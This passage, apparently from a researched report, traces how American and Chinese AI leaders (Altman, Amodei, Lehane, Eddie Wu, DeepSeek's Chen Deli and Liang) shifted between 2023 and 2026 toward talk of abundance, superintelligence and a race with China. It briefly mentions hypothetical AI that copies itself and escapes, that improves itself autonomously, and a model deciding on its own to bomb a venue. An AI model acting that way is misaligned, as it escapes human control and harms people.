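Amodei returned to the subject of China in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia's shares had dropped by about 17%, and many people were asking whether American limits on chip exports had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who could not get enough chips were learning to use the ones they had more efficiently.

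Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, drew the opposite conclusion. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. He was certain that American companies would have them. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take the lead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China didn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead might turn into a lasting one. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep the chips out of China. He wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

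Amodei replied to the claim that the controls had failed by saying that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, within a factor of two or three of what the big American AI companies had. He argued that the controls were never meant to stop shipments of that size, and that scarcity was not the main reason for DeepSeek's ingenuity. Brookings and Amodei could both be partly right, since engineers can learn to be efficient during a shortage and still lack the millions of chips they need later. Liang had named the chip embargo as his company's problem six months before, which suggests that the controls did hurt DeepSeek.

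Amodei's reasoning depends on a mild form of recursive self-improvement, which he treats as an advantage for whoever achieves it first. Ten months earlier in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists, with Zhang Peng of Zhipu among the signatories, had listed AI that improves itself autonomously as a red line. Amodei had in mind AI that helps human researchers, which is a step toward autonomous self-improvement but not quite the same.

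The Washington Times (2025) reported that President Trump had scrapped Joe Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office and ordered a new "AI Action Plan", for which the White House was collecting proposals. OpenAI's proposal, submitted in March and signed by its vice president of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), begins with a quotation from Trump about "global dominance". Lehane described an American industry approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He called for "freedom of intelligence", meaning that people should be free to benefit from AGI without interference from autocrats or "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

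American states had introduced 781 AI bills that year. Lehane first proposed that federal law override state rules on the security of frontier models for companies that joined a voluntary federal programme. He also proposed sorting countries into three tiers for exports and shutting China out of American AI altogether. Finally, he asked for the right to train models on copyrighted material. He argued that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

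Lehane cited DeepSeek as proof that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He called the company "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but offered no evidence in that passage. Liang had said that his hedge fund paid for the research. Amodei was gentler in January, when he called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", though he added that they were beholden to an authoritarian government.

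### Altman before Congress, 2023 and 2025

Altman's two appearances before Congress are the fairest way to measure the change, because the speaker and the kind of occasion are the same. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 was about how to oversee AI, while the Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025 was about how to beat China.

Altman asked in 2023 for a federal agency to issue compulsory licences for large models, but by 2025, according to Fortune, he was warning against regulation that would slow American AI down. In Lehane's submission, two months before the second hearing, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. It proposed that the government still test frontier models, but only those of companies that volunteered, and that these companies receive protection from liability in return.

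The dangers that OpenAI's leaders stressed also changed. In 2023 Altman said his worst fear was "significant harm to the world", and he wanted testers to check whether a model could copy itself and escape. In 2025 he stressed the danger that regulation would put the United States in second place. OpenAI still talked about dangerous capabilities. Lehane mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are dangers from people misusing AI rather than from the AI itself. He treated them as matters of national security, alongside Chinese espionage.

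The first hearing did not focus on China, and a month later Altman invited Chinese researchers to help with alignment. By the second hearing, OpenAI was citing competition with China to support all its main proposals.

Some of this contrast comes from the subjects the committees chose, since witnesses at a hearing on competition will talk about it. The 2023 scheme and the 2025 proposals are also more alike than the word "licence" suggests, because both would have burdened OpenAI's current business very little. The main difference is that the 2025 proposals no longer demanded that governments be able to stop a future model.

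### Superintelligence for everyone

In June 2025, a month after the second hearing, Altman wrote about abundance again in *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. He wrote that scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times as productive. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and described OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company" before anything else.

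Altman gets a yes on three of the five questions: the goal, recursive self-improvement and abundance. Loss of control is a borderline case. He put solving the alignment problem first on his list of things to do, but his example of misaligned AI was the social media feed that keeps people scrolling. Competition is a no, because he did not mention China and wanted superintelligence to be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", with no exception for his own company or country. Three months earlier his company had told the White House that American AI must prevail, a difference that is hard to explain except by the change of audience.

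Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

Mark Zuckerberg joined in at the end of July 2025 with a letter on "personal superintelligence", the idea that each person should have their own superintelligence to help with their goals. This version of abundance suits Meta, which has billions of individual users and had recently set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence. Unlike the leaders who had turned away from extinction warnings, Zuckerberg had never made any.

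By October 2025, OpenAI had combined abundance and competition into one argument about electricity. In a second letter to the White House, Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. He argued that this construction would both keep America ahead of China and create work for electricians and mechanics. According to OpenAI's own analysis, the first trillion dollars invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic growth over three years.

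### Why the message changed

The leaders may have changed their minds about the danger, though Altman's beliefs may have changed less than what he chose to talk about. There is some evidence that the leaders had grown more confident about their technology. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" and was turning towards superintelligence (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). But he could be confident about building AGI without being confident about controlling it. In 2023 he and his co-founders had called the safety of superintelligence an open research question, and alignment was still a problem to solve in June 2025. The 2023 proposal had also already promised great wealth.

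The new administration explains much of the language of 2025. OpenAI was clearly writing for the administration when it quoted the president on the first page of its AI Action Plan proposals and Lehane repeatedly used the word "freedom". Lehane told Fox Business that the administration had been "incredibly accessible" for detailed talks on AI strategy, according to *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. But Altman's newspaper article came out more than three months before the election, so Trump's victory cannot have started the shift in language.

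DeepSeek's R1 also came too late to explain the turn to competition with China. Altman had described the race with China six months before its release, and Amodei had argued for stronger export controls a few weeks before it. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before the company became well known. R1 gave American AI leaders a vivid example of Chinese competition and probably made officials more willing to listen to them.

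The need for money is the explanation that fits the dates best. When Altman published "The Intelligence Age", OpenAI was reportedly about to raise around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, and Axios noted that this gave him "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. Thirteen months later, the company was planning to spend more than $400 billion on data centres within three years. Investors want to hear about large returns and governments that must approve power lines want to hear about national strength, so talking about extinction doesn't help with either. Still, the companies also needed money in 2023, when their leaders were signing warnings. In an earlier pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic even used the logic of the race, saying that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone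 to catch up".

Most likely, the rising cost of AI pushed American leaders to talk about abundance and competition with China in 2024, and the new government in Washington rewarded them for it in 2025. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because Amodei argued for tighter chip controls on grounds that he had already worked out in detail and seems to have believed.

### Was there a race?

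Critics said the race was largely an American story. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled his paper on it *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In the passages Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the strong version of the race assumes, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that a lead can become permanent beyond a certain point. He found such a point plausible, so the disagreement was less about the technology than about whether China was pursuing the same goal.

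Much of the record from 2024 and early 2025 supports the critics. Altman and Lehane both relied on China's aim of leading the world by 2030, a target that dates from 2017 and concerns AI in general. Lehane put it in the same sentence as AGI, which makes it sound like a deadline for superintelligence. Robin Li, the best-known Chinese chief executive on the subject, was telling his industry to build fewer models. Even in early 2026, Chan found that Beijing was not acting like a government sprinting for AGI, which would, for example, rush to import the best American chips.

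Chinese AI companies were nonetheless capable, whatever Beijing intended. Amodei's view is more useful evidence of this than Lehane's, because Amodei thought much of the alarm about DeepSeek was overstated. He judged that its V3 model, the basis for R1, came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, and that its engineers had made "genuine and impressive innovations". Lehane put R1 "at best on par with several US models", which was still a remarkable concession about a company few Americans had heard of a month or two before. Liang had been naming AGI as his goal since 2023, so at least one very capable Chinese company was pursuing it too.

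The critics make a stronger case than their opponents about the Chinese state, but a weaker one about Chinese companies. American leaders had a reason to hurry even if they were wrong about Beijing's plans, because a capable rival might change its plans. A Chinese official who read Amodei's essay would likewise have had a fairly good reason to start racing, because it showed that a leading American developer wanted democracies to gain military superiority through AI and isolate their adversaries until they gave up.

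### Those who kept warning

The turn was sharpest at OpenAI. At Anthropic, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he and the company would probably keep talking mostly about risks, because the benefits would largely come by themselves while the risks depended on what people did. He also thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting one's own business. He did keep talking about risks, though Barkett would call his explanation a rhetorical move. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

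Others kept talking about the safety of superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, the third author of OpenAI's 2023 proposal, left the company in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Amadori and colleagues surveyed expert opinion in September 2025 and found three main schools of thought, one of which was still that people would lose control of superintelligence. People who held this view and people who believed in a race largely agreed on how fast AI would improve and how powerful it would become, but they disagreed on whether the winner could control what it had built.

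## 2025: Chinese companies name superintelligence as a goal after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it for free. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, a few months earlier. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast on AI policy, Helen Toner put the gap between o1 and R1 at three months, the smallest she had seen between an American model and its Chinese counterpart. Two years before the interview, she had co-written an article that put China two to three years behind.

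The three-month gap made China look closer than it was. Toner recalled that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the first reasoning model would be the easiest to reproduce, because such models were new and had so far used little computing power. OpenAI previewed the next model in the series, o3, in December 2024. Nine months later Toner knew of no Chinese model that matched it, and she estimated the overall gap at six to twelve months.

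After R1's release, Beijing held DeepSeek up as a symbol of China's technological ability and its resilience against American sanctions, according to *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK. In February, Liang Wenfeng met Xi Jinping at a televised meeting with entrepreneurs.

Official approval mattered because the heads of China's big tech companies had spent more than four years avoiding grand statements. The writer Afra Wang, in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), traces this caution to 2020, when China's financial regulators stopped the share sale of Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised them. A wider campaign against tech platforms followed in 2021. Regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion, and the head of the delivery company Meituan got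 into trouble for posting a Tang dynasty poem that some people read as criticism of the state. Founders learned to talk about compliance and stability. Wang says DeepSeek ended this period because its success suggested that outsiders had underestimated Chinese AI and that American companies' greater resources mattered less than people had thought.

### Alibaba's earnings call

On 20 February 2025, a month after R1, Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI". He did not mention AGI in his prepared remarks, which covered cloud computing, shopping and investment plans. According to the transcript in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, he raised it after Alicia Yap of Citigroup asked what AI would do for cloud revenue and profits and how much Alibaba meant to spend. Wu said he would start with why the company was investing so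 aggressively.

The words are an interpreter's, and Alibaba warned listeners that the original Chinese would prevail if the two differed. Still, the ambiguity of 通用人工智能 is not a problem here, because Alibaba (2025) also used "artificial general intelligence" and "primary objective" in its own English account of the call, and Wu defined AGI as AI that can achieve or replace 80% of human capabilities.

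Wu gave two reasons for the goal. The first was that all existing uses of AI, such as search and content creation, had appeared because models kept getting more intelligent, so he expected more intelligent models to create more uses. The second was that AGI would be worth a great deal of money, because wages for mental and physical work make up around half of the world's GDP and AGI could significantly influence or even replace that half. This estimate is rough, since an AI with 80% of human abilities would not take over all paid work, and customers would be unlikely to pay as much for it as for the people it replaced. Wu was telling investors how large the market might be, and he did not mention the people who now earn those wages.

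Alex Yao of JPMorgan then asked whether DeepSeek's good, free models meant that the money in AI had moved from models to computing power. Wu accepted much of this. He said the differences between companies' models were narrowing, as were those between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. But he argued that cloud computing was the clearest way to earn money from AI because all models have to run somewhere. He compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud network to the power grid.

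This answer makes AGI look less necessary to Alibaba, since a company can run a grid without owning the power stations. If DeepSeek's free models bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, Alibaba could leave AGI to DeepSeek. Wu replied that nobody yet knew how future models would make money, and that models able to replace engineers and scientists would be a different stage altogether. Pursuing AGI is a reasonable bet for a company with plenty of cash, but the cloud business would probably have justified much of the investment without it.

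It's hard to say how much of this was due to R1. OODA Loop, quoting a Bloomberg report, linked Wu's remarks to the "recent mania" over DeepSeek. Wu said that demand for inference, which means running finished models for users, had exploded since the Spring Festival, which began nine days after R1's release. But Yap pointed out that Alibaba's capital spending had almost doubled in a single quarter, to 31 billion yuan, and that quarter ended three weeks before R1 came out, so R1 can't have started the spending. It may have led Alibaba to expand its plans, and it probably made it easier for Wu to give AGI as the reason for them.

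Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 11% that day, partly on strong sales and perhaps partly on its AI ambitions. But in April, Jack Ma said that AI should serve people and not lord it over them (Ding, 2025).

### Wu's three stages

Wu went further on 24 September 2025, at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou. AGI had been the company's main objective in February, but he now said that it appeared inevitable and was only "a new beginning", because AI would go on to become superintelligence. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has a full English translation of the speech, under the heading "The Path Toward ASI".

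The meaning of the 80% figure changed between February and September. In February, analysts heard AGI described as AI that could do or replace 80% of what people can do. In September, developers heard that its purpose was to free people from 80% of their routine work so that they could create and explore. The September claim is smaller, since routine work is only part of what people do.

Wu said superintelligence would go much further, creating "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" who would solve problems in medicine, materials, clean energy and climate, and even make interstellar travel possible. He described three stages leading to superintelligence.

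Wu called the first stage the emergence of intelligence, in which AI learns from people. He said the internet had turned almost all human knowledge into digital text, and models trained on that text had learned to hold a conversation, understand what a person wants and reason in several steps. As evidence of their progress, he cited AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

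Wu thought the world was already in the second stage, autonomous action, in which AI assists people. A person sets a goal, and the AI breaks it into smaller tasks and uses software or physical devices to carry them out. Most AI agents could still handle only short, standardised jobs. He argued that to take on longer ones they would have to write their own software, as a team of engineers does, so better coding was a necessary step towards AGI. He expected people to create agents by describing what they needed in ordinary language, and thought there might one day be more agents and robots than people.

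In the third stage, self-iteration, AI surpasses people. Wu thought this would take two things.

The first is raw data. Wu said AI had improved fastest in writing, mathematics and programming, where all the relevant knowledge already exists as text. In most other fields, AI gets only what people have chosen to write down. He gave the example of a car company planning next year's model from customer surveys and internal meetings. An AI with direct access to all the data from the vehicles, he said, could design a far better car than any number of discussions would produce. Self-driving software had already made a similar change, from following human-written rules to learning directly from sensors.

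The second is self-learning. Models would keep learning from every interaction, build their own training systems, improve the flow of data into them and upgrade the basic design of their own networks. After countless rounds of this, an early form of superintelligence would appear, and technological progress would speed up beyond what anyone can imagine.

Continual learning alone would not be recursive self-improvement, because a model can learn from experience and keep the design its makers gave it. Models that redesign themselves do meet the definition, so Wu gets a clear yes on recursive self-improvement, the second of the five questions, as well as on the goal and on abundance. He gets a no on national competition because he praised Alibaba's position in China and the world but didn't ask China to beat anyone.

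Wu was less definite in the speech about who will build AGI and superintelligence. In February he had said plainly that Alibaba was pursuing AGI. In September he said that its investment would help the industry develop and "welcome the era of ASI", which could also mean selling computing power to whoever builds it. He also gave no date for either.

### Cloud computing and open models

Wu spent much of the rest of the speech on two business forecasts. The first was that large models would become the next operating system, the layer through which people use everything else on a computer. The second was that the "super AI cloud", a worldwide network of data centres full of AI chips, would become the next computer.

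The first forecast explains why Alibaba gives models away. Wu wanted its Qwen models to be the Android of AI. Google gave Android to phone makers, who put it on most of the world's phones. Wu said Alibaba had released more than 300 Qwen models, which people had downloaded over 600 million times and adapted into more than 170,000 new versions. But Alibaba described Qwen2.5-Max, its flagship in February, as proprietary.

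The second forecast explains how Alibaba expects to recoup its spending on AI. Wu thought that only five or six companies in the world might eventually run clouds on the necessary scale, and he intended Alibaba to be one of them. It was spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years and planned to spend more. By 2032, he expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy as in 2022.

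The sum was large for China but much less so by American standards. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 alone at $650 billion, more than twelve times Alibaba's three-year figure. Wu said that AI clouds would need millions of processors but did not mention American export controls. Alibaba had already begun to work around them by training smaller models on chips of its own design, according to reports cited by Geopolitechs.

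Talk of superintelligence suited the cloud business, because an audience that believed every household and factory would soon have agents working around the clock would also believe in the demand for computing power. The 380 billion yuan is not strong evidence that Wu believed in superintelligence, since ordinary growth in cloud computing could justify a good part of it. If Wang is right about how cautious Chinese executives had become, the political risk of such talk counts in favour of Wu's sincerity. But that risk was probably much smaller in September 2025 than a year earlier, because DeepSeek was in official favour.

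### What Wu said about danger

Near the end, Wu asked how people would live with an intelligence greater than their own, and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He said programmers could already give AI a single instruction and have it build the system they needed overnight. Each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 advanced chips working for them, he added, and humanity would be stronger than ever. On jobs, he said only that every earlier revolution in productivity had also created new demands.

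Wu said nothing about losing control of a superintelligence, about criminals or armies misusing one, or about testing models before release. He said agents in the second stage would work towards "human-defined goals", but he didn't mention who would define the goals in the third stage, when models redesign themselves. He called self-learning "a critical milestone", whereas the red lines that Zhang Peng and others had signed in Beijing in March 2024 ruled out AI that improves itself autonomously.

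Wu's plan for open models makes the omission more serious. In her interview, Toner supported open models in general but made an exception for the most advanced ones. She wanted developers to keep those on their own servers for perhaps six to eighteen months, so they could withdraw a model or add safeguards if it behaved unexpectedly. She was talking about American companies, but the same reasoning would apply to Alibaba if it released a self-improving model for anyone to download, because it could not recall the copies.

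None of this shows that Alibaba's engineers ignored safety. Wu was giving a keynote to developers and customers, an occasion when speakers tend to be optimistic. But Altman had made alignment the first task in an equally optimistic essay three months earlier.

### DeepSeek's warning in Wuzhen

In November 2025, Alibaba and DeepSeek sent speakers to the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen. Wu repeated the commercial part of his September speech. According to tech360.tv, he said Alibaba's super AI cloud would meet the industry's massive demand for computing.

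DeepSeek attracted more attention because it rarely appeared in public, and its only appearance since January had been Liang's meeting with Xi. On 7 November it joined five other Hangzhou companies on stage, which make robots, video games, design software and brain–computer interfaces. The Chinese press calls the six companies the "six little dragons". The other five sent their founders or chief executives, while Liang sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli.

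Chen began by confirming DeepSeek's ambition. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports him as saying that AGI had been the company's fundamental goal from the start, and that DeepSeek deliberately passed up projects that would pay off quickly. He then set out a timetable of his own:

- For the next three to five years, people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon period" in which they solved harder problems together than either could alone. Tech companies should be evangelists and make AI available to everyone.
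- In five to ten years, AI would start to replace some workers. Companies should then become whistle-blowers.
- In ten to twenty years, AI might do most human work and shake the social order. Companies would have to be guardians who kept people safe and helped to rebuild society.

Chen wanted companies to warn about what their own products were doing to the labour market, including which jobs were at risk and which skills were losing their value. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* describes this as a call for companies to disclose which professions were likely to disappear. The term "whistle-blower" is slightly misleading here, because in English it usually means an employee who exposes wrongdoing.

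Wu had relied on the precedent of earlier revolutions, which created new demands as they made workers more productive. Chen did not think this precedent applied to AI. He said all earlier inventions were tools that human intelligence directed, whereas AI could become an intelligence in its own right and might surpass ours. If so, it could also do any new jobs it created, and people who lost their jobs might not find others. Chen's argument is stronger if AI becomes as capable as both men expected. New demands have kept people employed until now because only people could meet most of them, and the superintelligence Wu expected could presumably meet them too.

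Chen saw the danger in the same half of world GDP that Wu had presented to investors as an opportunity in February. He told the audience he was "extremely positive about the technology" but expected its effect on society to be negative. Yet he didn't want anyone to stop. According to tech360.tv, he thought slowing or halting AI was unrealistic while there was so much profit in it, and he said one could even measure the success of the AI revolution by whether "it replaces the vast majority of human jobs".

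Chen's warning was about unemployment and social disorder, so it does not address the third of the five questions, on loss of control or extinction. He came close when he spoke of AI surpassing human intellect and of companies keeping people safe, but he did not say that AI might act against its makers. It was still more of a warning than Liang had given in his 2023 and 2024 interviews. It also committed DeepSeek to very little, since by Chen's own timetable the company's duty in 2025 was to promote AI, and its duty to warn would not begin until about 2030.

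### Whether any of this was new

Wang saw Wu's September speech as a break with the past. She had previously described an AGI "faith gap" between the two countries, writing that people in the Chinese industry constantly talked about AGI without believing in it. Their leaders preferred to talk about "empowering thousands of industries", and she could think of no Chinese equivalent of Demis Hassabis or Ilya Sutskever. Wu was an unlikely person to fill that role because he rarely spoke in public and was nicknamed Alibaba's most mysterious founder. Wang thought he was now the first head of a major Chinese tech company to preach superintelligence seriously.

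She found the speech unoriginal. It borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley, and she compared Wu to a beginner playing the part of an American tech prophet. But she was struck that Chinese companies, which the rest of the world had treated as fast and efficient manufacturers, were starting to offer their own picture of the future.

She was also unsure how much substance it had. She had just spent five weeks in China, where she saw a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other air conditioner, and a smart mirror that checked whether visitors had applied sunscreen evenly. At a vast, half-empty AI campus in Shanghai, a professor told her the whole project was "just real estate".

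In the same month as Wu's speech, 80,000 Hours asked Toner whether China was really racing to build AGI. Her answer was about what Chinese organisations were pursuing rather than what their leaders were saying on stage. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, had recently argued in print that the United States was wrong to concentrate on AGI and that China was right to concentrate on applications. Toner said that two of her Georgetown colleagues, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, had already corrected this, and that China could "walk and chew gum at the same time", pursuing AGI as well as the applications promoted by the government's "AI+" campaign.

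The record supports Toner and shows that Chinese interest in AGI was already several years old. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a paper from her centre, CSET, examines Chinese work that might lead to AGI or superintelligence. It describes the AI of the time as mostly limited to niche areas, which suggests that CSET was following the subject before chatbots became common. DeepSeek and Moonshot had been aiming at AGI since 2023. American commentators who thought in 2025 that China cared only about applications had overlooked this evidence.

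Wang and Toner can both be right. Several Chinese founders had wanted AGI for years, but they ran start-ups and few people abroad were listening. Wu ran one of the country's largest companies, with shareholders in New York, and he spoke of superintelligence at its main public event of the year. The faith gap Wang described may well apply to most of the people she met, but it is harder to defend as a description of the whole industry, because DeepSeek was turning down quick profits to pursue AGI long before her essay. Even in 2026, Brookings found that Chinese AI companies discussed AGI much less than American ones did, and named Liang and Wu as exceptions. The evidence that Chinese companies had adopted superintelligence as a goal in 2025 comes mostly from one chief executive, Wu.

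The Chinese government did not follow Wu, at least in public. Wang cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who noted that the new national AI+ policy was mostly about using today's AI and did not mention AGI as a driver of the changes it planned. Toner counted DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese companies as believers in AGI, but doubted that the leadership shared their belief. On the leadership, she sided with the sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic to which she referred listeners. The two argue over the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, and the sceptic points out that an AI "megaproject" that had excited foreign observers came to only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. Toner added that the American government did not seem especially convinced about AGI either.

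## 2026: Chinese leaders describe the road to AGI and admit a gap

Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in the same week of January 2026 and raised more than a billion dollars between them. That Saturday, 10 January, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie told the AGI-Next summit in Beijing that China's gap with the United States in large models "might still be widening".

After Chinese companies released a run of strong open models in 2025, some people concluded that China had overtaken the United States. Tang thought their comparison was flawed because it left out closed models, which include most of the leading American ones. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said Chinese developers were "playing in open source to make ourselves feel good".

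Later the moderator of a panel asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question. Pressed for a number, he said 20%, and added that even this was very optimistic. ChinaTalk's transcript and the one in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) both have 20%, in answer to a question that named no American company. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* instead reported a less than 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic.

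Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much. He also thought it mattered that OpenAI and its rivals put a large part of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while his own team needed most of its chips just to serve existing customers. He saw one consolation in the shortage, since a team short of chips has to design its algorithms and computing systems together, which a rich team has little reason to do.

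Lin also described a chance Alibaba had missed. In 2021 the company's chip designers asked him whether language models would still use the Transformer, their standard design, in three years, because a new chip takes about that long to develop. He answered that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The Transformer is still the standard, and he regretted not pushing the designers harder.

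Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and called the probability quite high, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce what others have shown to be possible. But when the moderator asked which company would most likely lead the next big change in method, Yao named OpenAI. His optimism was mostly about catching up. He said China lacked advanced chipmaking machines, a mature market for business software, and enough people willing to take big risks. Chinese researchers preferred problems already shown to be solvable, so they tended to avoid continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its developer has trained it.

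Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, said in an interview on NetEase that the gap between Chinese and American AI widens and narrows. He estimated it at three months when DeepSeek released R1, perhaps twelve months after Google's Gemini pulled ahead, and about six months on average. He compared the American breakthroughs to the moon landing, which was hardest the first time.

The speakers may have had a motive for sounding pessimistic. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who thought they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, which China was reportedly about to allow. That would explain why they talked so much about chips, but not Yao's complaints about risk-taking or Tang's remark about open models, neither of which would help anyone get an import permit. Tang also had newly listed shares to consider,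 which gave him a reason to sound optimistic. It makes sense to take most of what they said at face value.

### Learning, autonomy and fear

The speakers at AGI-Next agreed more closely about what today's models lack. Zhipu had turned to programming and agents in 2025 because it thought chat was reaching its limits, according to Caixin Global (2026). Tang listed things people do that models can't yet do well: combine sight, sound and touch into one picture of the world, remember and keep learning, and reflect on their own behaviour. He thought machines might become self-aware and that the possibility was worth exploring.

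Tang also used the word "superintelligence", but he meant something much more modest than Eddie Wu had in 2025. He said that computers can store more than people, search faster, and write programs too complex for people to handle, and that a system combining these strengths might exceed human abilities in certain areas.

Yao said that AI had already begun to teach itself. He said Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project, and that the company behind the programming tool Cursor was retraining its models on users' data every few hours. (MiniMax made a similar claim about its own code in February.) Yao expected change to be gradual rather than sudden. He thought the biggest obstacle was a lack of imagination, because nobody had decided what a self-learning system would have to do to convince people. It might have to make money by trading, for example, or solve a scientific problem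 that had defeated everyone.

Lin expected future models to respond to their surroundings and decide what to do without waiting for a person's instructions. In the Geopolitechs transcript, he says he is less afraid of models saying the wrong thing than of models doing the wrong thing, such as throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He calls this "behavioral safety" and compares the remedy to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. ChinaTalk, which cut the discussion by half, left this passage out. The passage is the closest that any company speaker on the panel came to discussing loss of control, because the harm would follow from the model's own decision. Lin still called self-learning with real agency a critical next step.

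Yang Zhilin of Moonshot clearly supports AGI as a goal. According to ChinaTalk's summary of his talk, he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's own model, about why people should keep developing AGI. The answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. The summary mentions no particular danger, so it is hard to know which fear Yang had in mind.

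Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, closed the summit with its fullest discussion of danger. He said that people wanted AI to do ever more complex work but feared that it would surpass them and become a "subject" with demands of its own. He told the company leaders that they didn't need to think as far ahead as conscious machines but did have to consider alignment and governance. He wasn't sure that machines should align with humans, whom he called greedy and deceptive, and he thought it more important to govern researchers and users than machines. In 2023, too, Chinese academics had said more about the dangers than executives had.

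### The leaked transcript

DeepSeek did not attend AGI-Next, and the views of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, in 2026 are known mainly from a leak. On 22 July, a long Chinese document began to circulate that appeared to record a nearly four-hour closed-door meeting between Liang and a group of investors. Feng (2026) dates the meeting to May and notes that DeepSeek did not confirm that the document was authentic. Fortune (2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified it either.

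The document is probably authentic in substance. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had suspended a new round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had said to investors. The details also fit a meeting in May, although a careful forger could have managed that. Liang says that DeepSeek's last release was probably at the end of April and that the next might come at the end of June.

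The transcript's wording is less reliable. The Chinese text on Gelonghui, an investment site, has many transcription errors, and other copies differ from it. In that text, Liang says the openness of a rival, whose name is replaced with asterisks, feels "forced" (被迫). In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations, the rival is Zhipu and its openness feels "chased" (被追). The two versions differ by one character but give Zhipu rather different motives. An argument can therefore rest on points Liang makes repeatedly, but not on a single word.

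Liang was speaking during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, which brought in about $7 billion by June. He himself put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and a national AI investment fund 1 billion, according to a Chinese report translated in Sinocism (2026).

### Liang's steps to AGI

Liang compares the development of AI to a staircase on which each step depends on the ones below it. Language models came first. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought reasoning, the method behind R1. He says this method took AI past the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming problems, then reached its limit without producing AGI. The step for 2026 is agents, and he expects them to reach a limit too.

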